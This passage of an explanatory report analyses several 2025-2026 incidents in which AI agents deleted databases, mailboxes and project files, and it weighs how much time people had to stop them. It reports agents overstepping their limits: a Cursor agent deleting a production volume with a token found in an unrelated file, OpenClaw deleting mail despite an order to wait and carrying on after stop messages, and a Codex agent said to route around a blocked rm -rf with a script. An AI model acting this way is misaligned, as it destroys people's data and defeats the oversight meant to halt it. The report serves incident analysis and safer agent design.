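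By default, Kiro asks its user for authorisation before any action, which might have prevented the deletion. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* quotes AWS as saying that users configure which actions Kiro may take. Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked before this deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that either it did not ask or someone approved its request without much thought.

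AWS also normally required a second person to approve such changes. But the engineers involved did not need that approval, according to the newspaper, and the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The last clear chance to refuse was therefore before the engineer let Kiro carry out its plan. A colleague asked to approve deleting a live environment could have taken an hour to decide. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which gives a colleague that chance whether a person or an agent proposes the change.

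The report also described an earlier outage, which three employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error, then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

### A missing state file at DataTalks.Club (February 2026)

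Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses have drawn more than 100,000 sign-ups. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev explains how this happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and a later Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds some details.

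Terraform sets up cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. It keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages, and relies on that list to decide what to create or delete. The same command can therefore be harmless or disastrous depending on which state file is in the folder:

| What the state file lists | What `terraform apply` does | What `terraform destroy` does |
|---|---|---|
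| Nothing | Creates everything in the descriptions | Deletes nothing |
| Newly made duplicates | Creates whatever is still missing | Deletes the duplicates |
| The live course platform | Makes only the changes needed | Deletes the live course platform |

Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS. Claude advised him to use a separate Terraform project, but he added the site to the one that managed the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. At about 10 pm he started the deployment from a new laptop. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing platform as if it had never been built.

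Claude reported that it needed to create about a hundred resources, but Grigorev had expected five or six. He was running Claude Code without permission checks, so the agent was already creating them while he took in the number. He stopped it partway through, but some duplicate resources remained.

In dsr12's *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of the incident, a commenter called grizmaldi wrote that Terraform separates planning from applying so that someone can check the plan first, and called it "insane" to read the plan while the changes were already under way. The criticism is fair, and it applies even more strongly to what Grigorev did next.

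Grigorev asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates. In the interview he recalls telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the production state file, and copied the archive to the laptop. Thinking the clean-up had finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state file replaced the temporary one without Grigorev noticing.

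While deleting duplicates one at a time, the agent found some that it could not remove. It announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources and could delete them more cleanly. That would have been correct before the production state file was in place, but now the command deleted the database, the servers, the private network and the load balancers (which distribute visitors among servers).

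Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a set-up mistake on the new laptop that left the software unable to determine what was safe to delete. But the missing file caused only the duplicates. The deletion became possible because of when the correct file was later added.

Grigorev's last certain chance to refuse came when the agent announced `terraform destroy`. He writes that the idea "looked logical" and that he did not stop the agent, while Rootly says he approved the command. In both accounts, he knew which command was coming. He knew Terraform well enough to teach it, but he did not know that the state file had changed, so more time to consider the command might not have helped him.

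A list of targets might have let Grigorev stop the deletion. Terraform normally prints what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve command", which skips that step. The list would have included the production database by name, and he could have recognised it without working out how it got there.

Stopping Terraform midway might have saved some of the servers. It would have saved the database only if Terraform had not yet requested its deletion, and neither account gives the order of the deletions or how long they took. Grigorev discovered the loss when the course website stopped loading.

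### How AWS restored a backup that its customer could not see

Grigorev was calm at first because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 am. He found a record of the backup but could not open the backup itself. AWS had deleted the automated backups along with the database, as it does by default. It presumably made no final snapshot either, because Grigorev writes that the request was to delete everything.

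| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 pm, 26 February | Terraform deletes the platform |
| Midnight | Grigorev pays for a higher level of AWS support, adding about 10% to his bill |
| 12:30 am, 27 February | AWS confirms that it still holds a snapshot |
| 1 to 2 am | He speaks to a support engineer, who passes the case to an internal team |
| 10 pm | The database is back |

AWS restored the snapshot to Grigorev's account about 24 hours after the deletion, and he used it to create a new database. One table held 1,943,200 rows. If this was the snapshot from 2 am on 26 February, it was about 21 hours old when the database was deleted, and any homework submitted in between would have been missing. Grigorev does not mention such a loss.

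The longer AWS guide tells customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". The AWS reference page warns that nobody can recover deleted automated backups, which this recovery seems to contradict. Grigorev did not know that night that recovery might be possible, and he began planning how to continue the course without the data.

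He has since created backups that Terraform can't delete and that remain if the database is deleted. Every night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it works. He moved the state file to online storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop, and turned on deletion protection. Claude Code can still help prepare Terraform plans, but he reads them and runs the commands himself.

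### An access token in an unrelated file (PocketOS, April 2026)

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the fullest account.

The agent encountered a credential mismatch, where a password or key did not match the one a service expected. Crane does not specify which. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a rented disk that keeps its contents when a server restarts, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the production database and was at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's software.

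To delete the volume, the agent needed a Railway token. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach a service. The agent attached the token to a request whose essential part was:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

A mutation is a request that changes something. The long code identifies the volume but does not show whether it belongs to staging or production. Railway accepted the token, deleted the volume and removed the customer's access to its backups.

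Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, The Verge advised readers to treat such details with caution because they come from the chatbot. The reply is no better evidence of the model's reasons than the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked". Its explanation is plausible, though, since the agent had been working in staging.

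Crane calls the reply a confession that lists the safety rules the agent violated. One prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. As quoted, that rule did not cover a request to a cloud provider. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, written in capitals, and said it had broken that one. Like Lemkin's code freeze, neither rule could have blocked the request.

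### What the nine seconds measure

Crane writes that the agent deleted the database and backups in a single API call and that "It took 9 seconds." He later calls this "a 9-second API call", so the figure covers only the request, probably from when the agent sent it until Railway answered. It excludes the time the agent spent investigating the mismatch, deciding to delete the volume and searching for a token. Crane published no log with times for these steps.

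News reports often used the figure more loosely. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, for example, says it took the agent only nine seconds to wipe the database and its backups, which readers could take as the length of the whole episode. The incident produced several other figures that are easy to confuse with one another:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
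| 9 seconds | The deletion request |
| 10 minutes | The time within which Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive |
| More than 30 hours | The time since the deletion when Crane published his post, still without a clear answer about recovery |
| 2 days | The time Railway took to recover the data |
| 3 months | The age of the backup PocketOS used in the meantime |

A user had at most nine seconds to stop the request. Railway began the deletion as soon as it accepted the request, which may have been within the first second, with the rest of the time spent waiting for a reply. Even with the full nine seconds, a user who took 10 seconds to respond, as assumed earlier, would have been too late.

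Anyone watching the agent before the deletion would have had more time to intervene. The agent was supposed to be fixing a staging environment, so its search for tokens in unrelated files would have been a reason to interrupt it. It is not known how long the search lasted, and Crane does not say whether anyone was at the screen.

The last chance to refuse would have been an approval prompt before the agent sent the request. Crane's complaint that there was "No confirmation step" refers to Railway's API, and he does not mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands. If it was, someone accepted the command; otherwise, the last human decision came earlier, when somebody chose to let commands run without approval.

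An approval prompt would have been more likely to stop this deletion than the Windows drive erasures caused by misplaced quotation marks, because the word `volumeDelete` was plainly visible. A user could have rejected it without knowing which volume the code identified, since the task did not call for deleting any volume.

### Thirty hours without an answer

Crane's post does not say how long PocketOS was completely down. By the time he wrote it, the company had restored the three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. More than 30 hours had passed without Railway being able to tell him whether it could recover the missing data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, which the post does not support.

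Because of the gaps, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company recovered the database and that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own backups. The recovered data probably came from these, though Abdelwahab does not explicitly say so. PocketOS may still have had to reconcile some records, because its customers had spent up to two days entering new bookings into the older copy.

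Crane had good reason to announce on Saturday that the data was gone, because he could see no backups and Railway would not say whether it had any. He was more careful than many people who report such losses, because he described the recovery as unresolved. He wrongly suspected that Railway had no way to recover the data.

### Backups that disappear with the original

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, and its documentation included the warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups let the owner restore an earlier version after someone damages a table or installs a faulty update, but they don't help if the whole volume is lost. Crane's argument that they give no protection against any failure that matters is therefore overstated.

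Moving the copy to another disk helps only if the same event can't remove both the copy and the original. Grigorev's automated backups were listed separately from his database in the AWS console, but AWS deleted both in the same operation.

Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance of losing a database and, independently, a 1% chance of losing its backup. The chance of losing both is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if every request that deletes the database also deletes the backup, the chance of losing both is at least as high as the chance of such a request. If an agent makes that request in one year out of a hundred, the chance of losing both is at least one in 100, and the backup gives no protection against the agent's mistake.

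Abdelwahab's account of PocketOS's own backups is somewhat different. He writes that the deletion carried over to them and made them "look unavailable" on Railway's website, which leaves open whether Railway had actually erased them. Either way, Crane could not restore from them.

### A token with more power than its job required

Crane had no idea that a token made for managing web addresses could delete a disk. He writes that Railway gave no warning and that every token is "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens and that PocketOS's had the widest access available. His description allows a rough comparison:

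| Type of access | What it reaches | Would it have prevented this deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token, as PocketOS had | Everything in the account | No |
| Workspace token | One workspace, which can hold several projects | Not if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Yes, if limited to an environment other than production |
| OAuth, a login for other companies' apps | Whatever the user grants the app | Possibly, but Railway designed it for a different purpose |

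Crane is therefore wrong that Railway had no way to limit a token to one environment. Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is also doubtful. PocketOS needed a token for its custom domains, and the domains that customers use normally belong to production. A token limited to production could still have deleted the production volume, unless Railway also restricted which operations the token could perform. Abdelwahab mentions no such restriction for project tokens. He concedes that Railway's set-up process made the widest token the easiest to create.

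The incident also shows why it is not enough to consider the permissions a user deliberately gives an agent. If an agent has permissions P₀ and can read files containing n tokens, with permissions P₁ to Pₙ, then it can do anything in the combined set:

**reach = P₀ ∪ P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ**

Limiting what other tokens can do doesn't protect a system if an agent can use one forgotten token with access to everything. PocketOS had assigned its agent to work in staging, but the token in the unrelated file also gave it access to production.

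### What Railway changed

Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups. Under the new rules, Crane would have had almost two days left to undo the deletion when he raised the alarm.

Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's post as an admission of some responsibility. Railway also plans to make it clearer how much access each token gives. It recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which is designed for AI tools. The user authorises the connection in a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. The connection's tokens expire quickly and are not stored in a file.

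Railway had promoted that same server the day before Crane's database disappeared, and Crane had criticised it for using the authorisation model that had just failed him. Abdelwahab describes short-lived, limited tokens, which answer much of this criticism. He also writes that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that does not follow, because an agent can misuse an approved tool if that tool can change or delete something important.

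His statement that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is more accurate if "this issue" means the immediate deletion of a volume through Railway's API. The delay does not protect a database's records from an agent that has the database password.

### The dispute over who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and, even more, Railway. He left the model's responsibility for a later article, but to rule out the reply that he should have bought a better model, he stressed that he had used the most capable and expensive one on offer, with explicit safety rules. The model nevertheless chose a deletion that nobody had requested, used a token meant for something else and, according to the explanation it generated, did not check the target. Abdelwahab, too, describes the deletion as the agent's decision, but adds that a "next word predictor" will behave like one.

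Crane supports his case against Cursor by quoting documentation about guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also cites a December 2025 bug in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". That bug affected Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from making changes, and Crane does not say that his agent was in that mode. His case would be stronger if he had published his approval settings.

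Railway's share of the blame is easier to establish. It already gave people 48 hours to change their minds after deleting a volume, but it had not extended this delay to deletions by programs. Abdelwahab explains that scripts rely on the API to carry out any valid request. This is a good reason not to add a confirmation step to the API, and one might not have helped anyway, because an agent can confirm a request as easily as it can send one. Crane wants confirmation by a route the agent cannot use, such as a text message. That would probably have saved his database, but it would also interrupt every script that routinely deletes test volumes, whereas a delay lets those scripts keep working.

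PocketOS can fairly be criticised for leaving a token with production access where the agent could read it, and for having no recent backup outside Railway although the documentation described the risk. TechSpot less fairly faults the company for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. By Crane's account, the agent's task was in a test environment, and it reached production with the token, which nobody had told it to use.

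Amazon made the agent, ran the cloud service and employed the engineer. It also sells the agent, which GeekWire notes made any story about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. By blaming the engineer's permissions, Amazon cleared its own product. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking whether they did, so the engineer was using a tool the company was pressing its staff to adopt.

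Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, not Anthropic's or AWS's, because he delegated commands he should have checked and relied on backups he had never fully tested. In the interview with Rootly, he adds that the underlying problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all. He doubts that blocking particular commands would solve it, and repeats a story he saw online about a Codex agent that was refused `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script to delete the files instead.

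As a partial remedy, he has put the new website in its own Terraform project, but he left it in the same AWS account as the course platform because running two accounts seemed too much work for one person. He says a larger team should keep development and production in separate accounts, so that an agent working in one cannot touch the other.

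## Deletions that a person could see happening (2026)

The deletions at AWS and Railway became final once the provider accepted a request, but a person can interrupt an agent that is deleting a mailbox or project folder item by item. In February 2026, Summer Yue of Meta watched an agent delete her email, told it three times to stop, and then ran to the computer hosting it. In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent warned the developer only after deleting the last file, so the developer never tried to stop it.

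### A mailbox clean-up that continued after three orders to stop

Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini, and takes instructions through messaging apps. Its work on a test inbox over several weeks had gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

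She then gave the agent access to her real inbox. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old messages in other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison 2026, quoting her posts).

The agent started deleting without asking. A screenshot that Yue posted on 23 February shows the agent's commands appearing in her chat as it ran them. A comment in one command reads "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. Another comment reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

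Yue sent four messages from her phone:

| Time | Message | Would OpenClaw's next version treat it as a stop command? |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | Yes |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | Probably not |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | Yes |

The agent kept issuing commands until Yue ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", which ended the deletion. She told the agent this afterwards in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

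The first three parts of her response (noticing, understanding and deciding) took about a minute. The fourth, acting, took at least two more minutes, plus the run to the computer. If her first order had worked, it would have come soon enough to save much of her mail.

### Why the instruction and the stop messages failed

Yue blames the start of the deletion on compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary. Her real inbox was "too huge", she wrote, and the summary lost her instruction to wait. The test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results there did not show that the agent would still follow the instruction afterward.

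This explanation is plausible because the agent was already archiving mail elsewhere, and without the instruction to wait, a request to check another inbox would look like more of the same work. Confirming it would require the summary, which the screenshot does not include. The agent's later statement, "I violated it", does not establish that it still had the instruction, because Yue had just complained that it was deleting mail without her approval and the agent could have been relying on her complaint alone.

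Compaction does not explain why the agent carried on after 6:01, when Yue had repeated her order. It probably continued because OpenClaw handled her orders as ordinary conversation. The screenshot does not show whether they waited in a queue while the agent worked or the model received them and continued anyway.

OpenClaw already had a list of stop phrases that the software acts on directly, without going through the model, but Yue's wording was evidently not on it. According to its release notes, version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and made the software accept trailing punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The notes don't mention Yue, but two of the additions match her messages. With that version installed, the agent would probably have stopped at 6:01.

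The stop phrase still has to be the whole message to work. This prevents an instruction such as "ask them to stop the newsletter" from halting the agent, but a frightened user who types "stop openclaw you're deleting everything" may not stop it.

When someone asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose, Yue called it a "Rookie mistake tbh", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She is right that a small test inbox was a poor guide to a large real one. But a user can reasonably expect "stop" to stop a program, and OpenClaw's quick change to its list suggests its developers agreed.

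### Whether the mail was recoverable

The deleted email was probably recoverable. The commands in the screenshot search Gmail, and the agent's comments describe moving messages to the trash. Users can restore messages from Gmail's trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. For accounts that an organisation manages, an administrator has another 25 days. Yue therefore had until late March to restore the messages, provided that nobody emptied the trash, which permanently deletes its contents, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*.

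A comment in a command describes what the model meant to do, and a Gmail program with enough permissions can also delete messages permanently. Yue's posts about the deletion and its cause don't mention any permanent loss or restoration.

Some headlines exaggerated the loss. One was *Meta exec goes viral after AI email assistant deletes her entire inbox*, but the agent was skipping recent mail and a list of messages to keep, and Yue stopped it before it finished. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

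### A test copy with links to the live files (Claude Code, September 2026)

The September report began as a Reddit post by a user whom the agent addressed as Craig. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds background.

Craig was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. Claude Code was to make the repairs in a copy of the project, called the mirror, and leave the working files alone. The first ten of the eleven jobs went well, and the eleventh was to rebuild the mirror.

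An existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, a kind of Windows link that looks like a folder but leads to another place on the disk. Here they led to the live project. With invented names, the problem looks like this:

| Path the script deletes | What is at that path | File that Windows deletes |
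|---|---|---|
| `mirror\notes\todo.txt` | An ordinary file in an ordinary folder | `mirror\notes\todo.txt` |
| `mirror\prices\2019.csv` | A file seen through a junction to `live\prices` | `live\prices\2019.csv` |

A safe script checks whether each folder is a link and, if so, removes the link without going inside. According to Craig's analysis, this script instead left the junctions in place and deleted what it found through them.

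The mirror was therefore never fully separate from the working files. An agent that edited a file through one of the junctions would also have changed the live version, so the arrangement was risky before anyone deleted anything. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, a web page that collects such reports, lists an earlier case in which `rm -rf` followed junctions and deleted a whole `C:\Users` directory.

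An approval prompt would not have helped Craig much. The task called for deleting the old mirror, so a script that deleted it would look right to anyone who had forgotten the junctions or did not know how the script treated them. Antipov describes what the script did but does not reproduce its text or report whether Craig approved it.

When the script had finished, the agent told Craig to stop and read, and that it had broken something.

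### How well the report is attested

Everything public about the deletion depends on Craig's post. The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, but it was gone by 25 September, when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it. InternetUA guesses that the post was removed because of a photograph of a screen, which would have no bearing on whether the story is true.

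The number of news reports adds little confirmation because some draw on others. TechRadar published another article two days later, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), and InternetUA's account comes from it. The summary in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which cites TechRadar, apparently does too. Antipov links to the original post and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

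The figures are consistent. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, which leaves 48,218. The mechanism is also familiar. This makes the report credible, but the 103 seconds and the file counts come from one person's reading of a log.

### What a stop after ten seconds would have saved

The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, or about 468 per second if the rate was constant. At that rate, Craig would have lost about 4,700 files (10% of the total) if the script had been stopped after 10 seconds, and about 28,000 (58%) if it had been stopped after 60 seconds.

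The rate was probably not constant, because the script was deleting two kinds of file. Counting the mirror's own files, it removed about 539 a second. If it happened to delete all of those first, it would have reached the live project only after 13.6 seconds. If it went through the junctions first, live files would have disappeared faster from the start:

| Script stops after | Live files lost at a constant rate | Mirror's own files deleted first | Live files deleted first |
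|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4,681 (10%) | 0 | 5,393 (11%) |
| 30 seconds | 14,044 (29%) | 8,848 (18%) | 16,180 (34%) |
| 60 seconds | 28,088 (58%) | 25,027 (52%) | 32,359 (67%) |
| 103 seconds | 48,218 (100%) | 48,218 (100%) | 48,218 (100%) |

The order matters most when the response is fast. After a minute, Craig would have lost more than half of the live files in all of these cases.

A stop at 10 seconds also assumes that Craig knew at once that something was wrong. He expected deletions, since the job was to clear the old mirror. If the screen had shown a running count, it would have looked suspicious only after about 13.6 seconds, when it passed 7,332, the number of files that belonged in the mirror. With the 10-second response time from the earlier examples, he would have stopped the deletions at about 24 seconds. At the constant rate, about 11,000 live files, or 23%, would have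 been lost by then. Only someone who knew the size of the mirror and was watching the count could have stopped the deletions that soon.

A command's running time can also overstate how long a user has to intervene. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes an agent admitting that a Windows delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed all of a web project's source code. Such a folder usually holds thousands of downloaded files and relatively little source code. Depending on the order of deletion, the week's work could have been gone within the first few seconds.

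### Why losing a tenth of a project can ruin it

Yue's emails did not depend on one another. If an agent deletes a tenth of a mailbox, the owner can still read the other nine tenths. The files in a software project refer to one another, and a program may not start if a single one is missing. Suppose a program needs 50 particular files and a random tenth of the project is gone. The chance that all 50 survive is

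**0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005**

or about one in 200. A script that works through folders in order does not delete at random, so it is more likely to remove some parts of a project completely and leave others untouched. The owner then has working parts, but may not have a working program.

The deletion also reached the `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. Git stores the contents of files separately from its index, a list of file names that refers to those contents. InternetUA reports that the deletion removed the contents but left the index. Craig could still see thousands of file names in Git, but he could not restore the files from it.

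The percentage of files deleted is especially misleading for this folder. Git often packs much of a project's history into one large file, so a script that has deleted just one of 48,218 files may already have removed most of the earlier versions.

If the `.git` folder had survived, Craig could have restored every file he had saved to Git. He could also have restored them from an up-to-date copy on another computer, but he admitted he had none. The mirror might have served as a partial copy, but the same script was deleting it. Most people who replied on Reddit blamed him for not keeping a separate copy. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't excuse a script that deleted live files when the task was to leave them alone. Some replies suggested recovery software or shadow copies, which are disk snapshots that Windows can make.

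### Four ways to stop a running agent

**A message to the model** normally has to wait for the running command to finish, and the model may not act on it. Craig's script apparently ran as one command, so a message would have reached the model only after the files were gone. Some newer connections shorten the wait. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for September 2026 describe correcting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it has finished a response, though the model can still get the correction wrong.

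A cancel key, such as Escape in Claude Code, works on the software around the model. OpenClaw's stop phrases do too, although they look like messages. A cancelled command may have started a separate program that keeps running in the background.

**Ending the process** means telling the operating system to shut a program down. Closing only the agent may leave a deletion script running, so the user has to end the script too. Yue killed everything, which was crude but saved her from working out which process was deleting her mail. Some agents also restart after being stopped. OpenClaw installs its central program as a background service "so it stays running", and a separate command, `openclaw gateway stop`, turns it off. In the September version, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart, so a user should check what the agent was doing before switching it back on.

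**Revoking access** means cancelling the login or token that the agent uses. The service then refuses the agent's next request, even if nobody can reach the computer that sends it. Google lets people use a browser to disconnect programs from their accounts, so Yue could in principle have done this from her phone. She would have had to know where the setting was, and Google might have taken a moment to apply the change. Revoking access would not have helped Craig, because a script needs no token to delete files on the computer it runs on.

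| Stop | Yue's email | Craig's files |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Failed | Too late, since the script ran as one command |
| Cancel key or recognised stop phrase | Would probably have worked at 6:01 | Would have saved the remaining files if it also ended the script |
| Ending the processes | Worked | Would have worked if the script was among them |
| Revoking access | Would have blocked further requests | No effect |

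Relying on the agent to stop itself is less certain than any of these methods. In July 2026, an empty variable turned a cache clean-up into `rm -rf /*` on a computer belonging to a heritage project of the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India. The deletion ran in the background for about four minutes. According to The CyberSec Guru, Claude Code tried to kill the deletion and then to shut down the Linux system it was running in. The safety classifier, a model that reviews the agent's commands, twice blocked these attempts as interference with running work.

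The classifier had allowed the deletion, whose text looked like routine maintenance, but blocked the remedy because its text looked disruptive. Udaya Kumar, who directs the project, stopped the deletion by typing `wsl --shutdown`, which turns off every Linux system running inside Windows. By then the society had lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites it had recorded.

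## What the timings have in common and where they differ

The table compares 18 losses from 2024 to 2026. Two of them repeat earlier patterns. In July 2026 an agent cleared the database of a web project hosted by Supabase, and in November another deleted a law professor's lecture notes. Seven losses have a known or approximate duration, from nine seconds to probably 22 minutes or more. For the other 11, nobody has published a time for the destructive step.

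| Loss | Duration of the destructive step | Source of the figure | Anyone watching? | Last chance to refuse | Why nobody took it | Data back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop, 2024 | Over 10 minutes for the whole run | His post | Not for 10 minutes, then yes | Before the restart | He was amused and let it continue | No files reported lost |
| Lemkin's database (Replit), July 2025 | Unknown | None | Unclear | Before the command ran | No approval prompt | Yes |
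| Gupta's folder (Gemini CLI), July 2025 | Unknown | None | Probably | Prompts for the moves, if they appeared | The commands looked right | Yes |
| Tassos's D: drive (Antigravity), November 2025 | Unknown | None | Unknown | When he turned on Turbo mode | No prompt for the command | Mostly, from his own copies |
| LovesWorkin's home directory (Claude Code), December 2025 | Unknown | None | Unknown | Probably when turning off prompts | Probably no prompt for the command | No |
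| Amazon's cost tool (Kiro), December 2025 | Unknown (the outage lasted 13 hours) | None for the deletion | Unknown | Before Kiro carried out its plan | No second approval needed | Service returned |
| Yue's email (OpenClaw), February 2026 | At least 3 minutes | Times on her messages | Yes | None, as the agent began without asking | Her stop messages failed | Probably recoverable |
| DataTalks.Club (Claude Code), February 2026 | Unknown | None | Yes | When the agent announced `terraform destroy` | The idea looked logical | Yes, after a day |
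| PocketOS (Cursor), April 2026 | 9 seconds | Crane's post | Unknown | A prompt, if one appeared | Unknown | Yes, after 2 days |
| 883 images (Cursor), 2026 | Unknown (perhaps 4 seconds) | Estimate only | Unknown | A prompt, if one appeared | Only a shell expert would see the error | No recovery reported |
| C: drive (Cursor), June 2026 | Probably 22 minutes or more | Cursor's log | Apparently not | When the user turned on auto-run | Probably no prompt for the command | Unknown |
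| Project folder (Codex), undated | About 14 seconds | Codex's timeout | Unknown | Unknown | Only an expert in Windows quoting would see the error | Unknown |
| Shumer's home directory (Codex), July 2026 | Unknown | None | Yes, by the end | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythic Society's archive (Claude Code), July 2026 | About 4 minutes | The CyberSec Guru | Yes, by the end | Unknown | The reviewing model allowed it | About 15% lost |
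| C: drive (Antigravity), July 2026 | Unknown | None | Unclear | A prompt, if one appeared | Perhaps a habit of approving | Mostly, from the cloud |
| Supabase database (Claude Opus 5), July 2026 | Unknown (the run took 10 minutes) | None for the reset | Unknown | When the developer gave access to live data | No prompt for the command | Partly |
| Craig's project (Claude Code), September 2026 | 103 seconds | Script's log, as Craig read it | Unknown | A prompt, if one appeared | Deleting the old copy was the task | No recovery reported |
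| Professor's notes (Claude), November 2026 | Unknown | None | No, he was at lunch | Unknown | He was away | Yes, from Dropbox |

Six of the seven known durations are longer than 10 seconds, the response time assumed in earlier examples. The 11 losses with unknown durations may include a larger share of fast ones, because a slow deletion is more likely to leave several timestamps. Some of the 11 came from database commands that probably finished in under a second.

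A fast deletion was not always permanent. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds and got it back, while Craig lost his files over 103 seconds and reported no recovery.

### Four causes and a group nobody can sort

| Main cause | Losses |
|---|---|
| Probably too fast to stop | Lemkin's database, PocketOS, the 883 images |
| Nobody watching | Shlegeris's desktop, the Cursor user's C: drive, the professor's notes |
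| Allowed without being understood | Gupta's folder, DataTalks.Club, the Supabase database, Craig's project |
| Stop attempted but ineffective or late | Yue's email, Shumer's home directory, the Mythic Society's archive |
| Too little evidence | Tassos's D: drive, LovesWorkin's home directory, Amazon's cost tool, the Codex project folder, the Antigravity user's C: drive |

An action is too fast for oversight if someone is watching, would recognise the command as wrong, and still cannot stop it in time. Nobody has shown that any of the three losses in the first row meets all three conditions. PocketOS comes closest, because the word `volumeDelete` would have alarmed an attentive user, but Crane does not say whether anyone was at the screen. It is also unclear whether Lemkin was present. The person whose images overwrote one another might have watched the whole script run without noticing anything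 wrong.

Shumer's case gives the claim some support, because he stopped the deletion and still lost most of his files. But the command may have been fast, or he may have noticed it late, and nobody has published the times that would show which.

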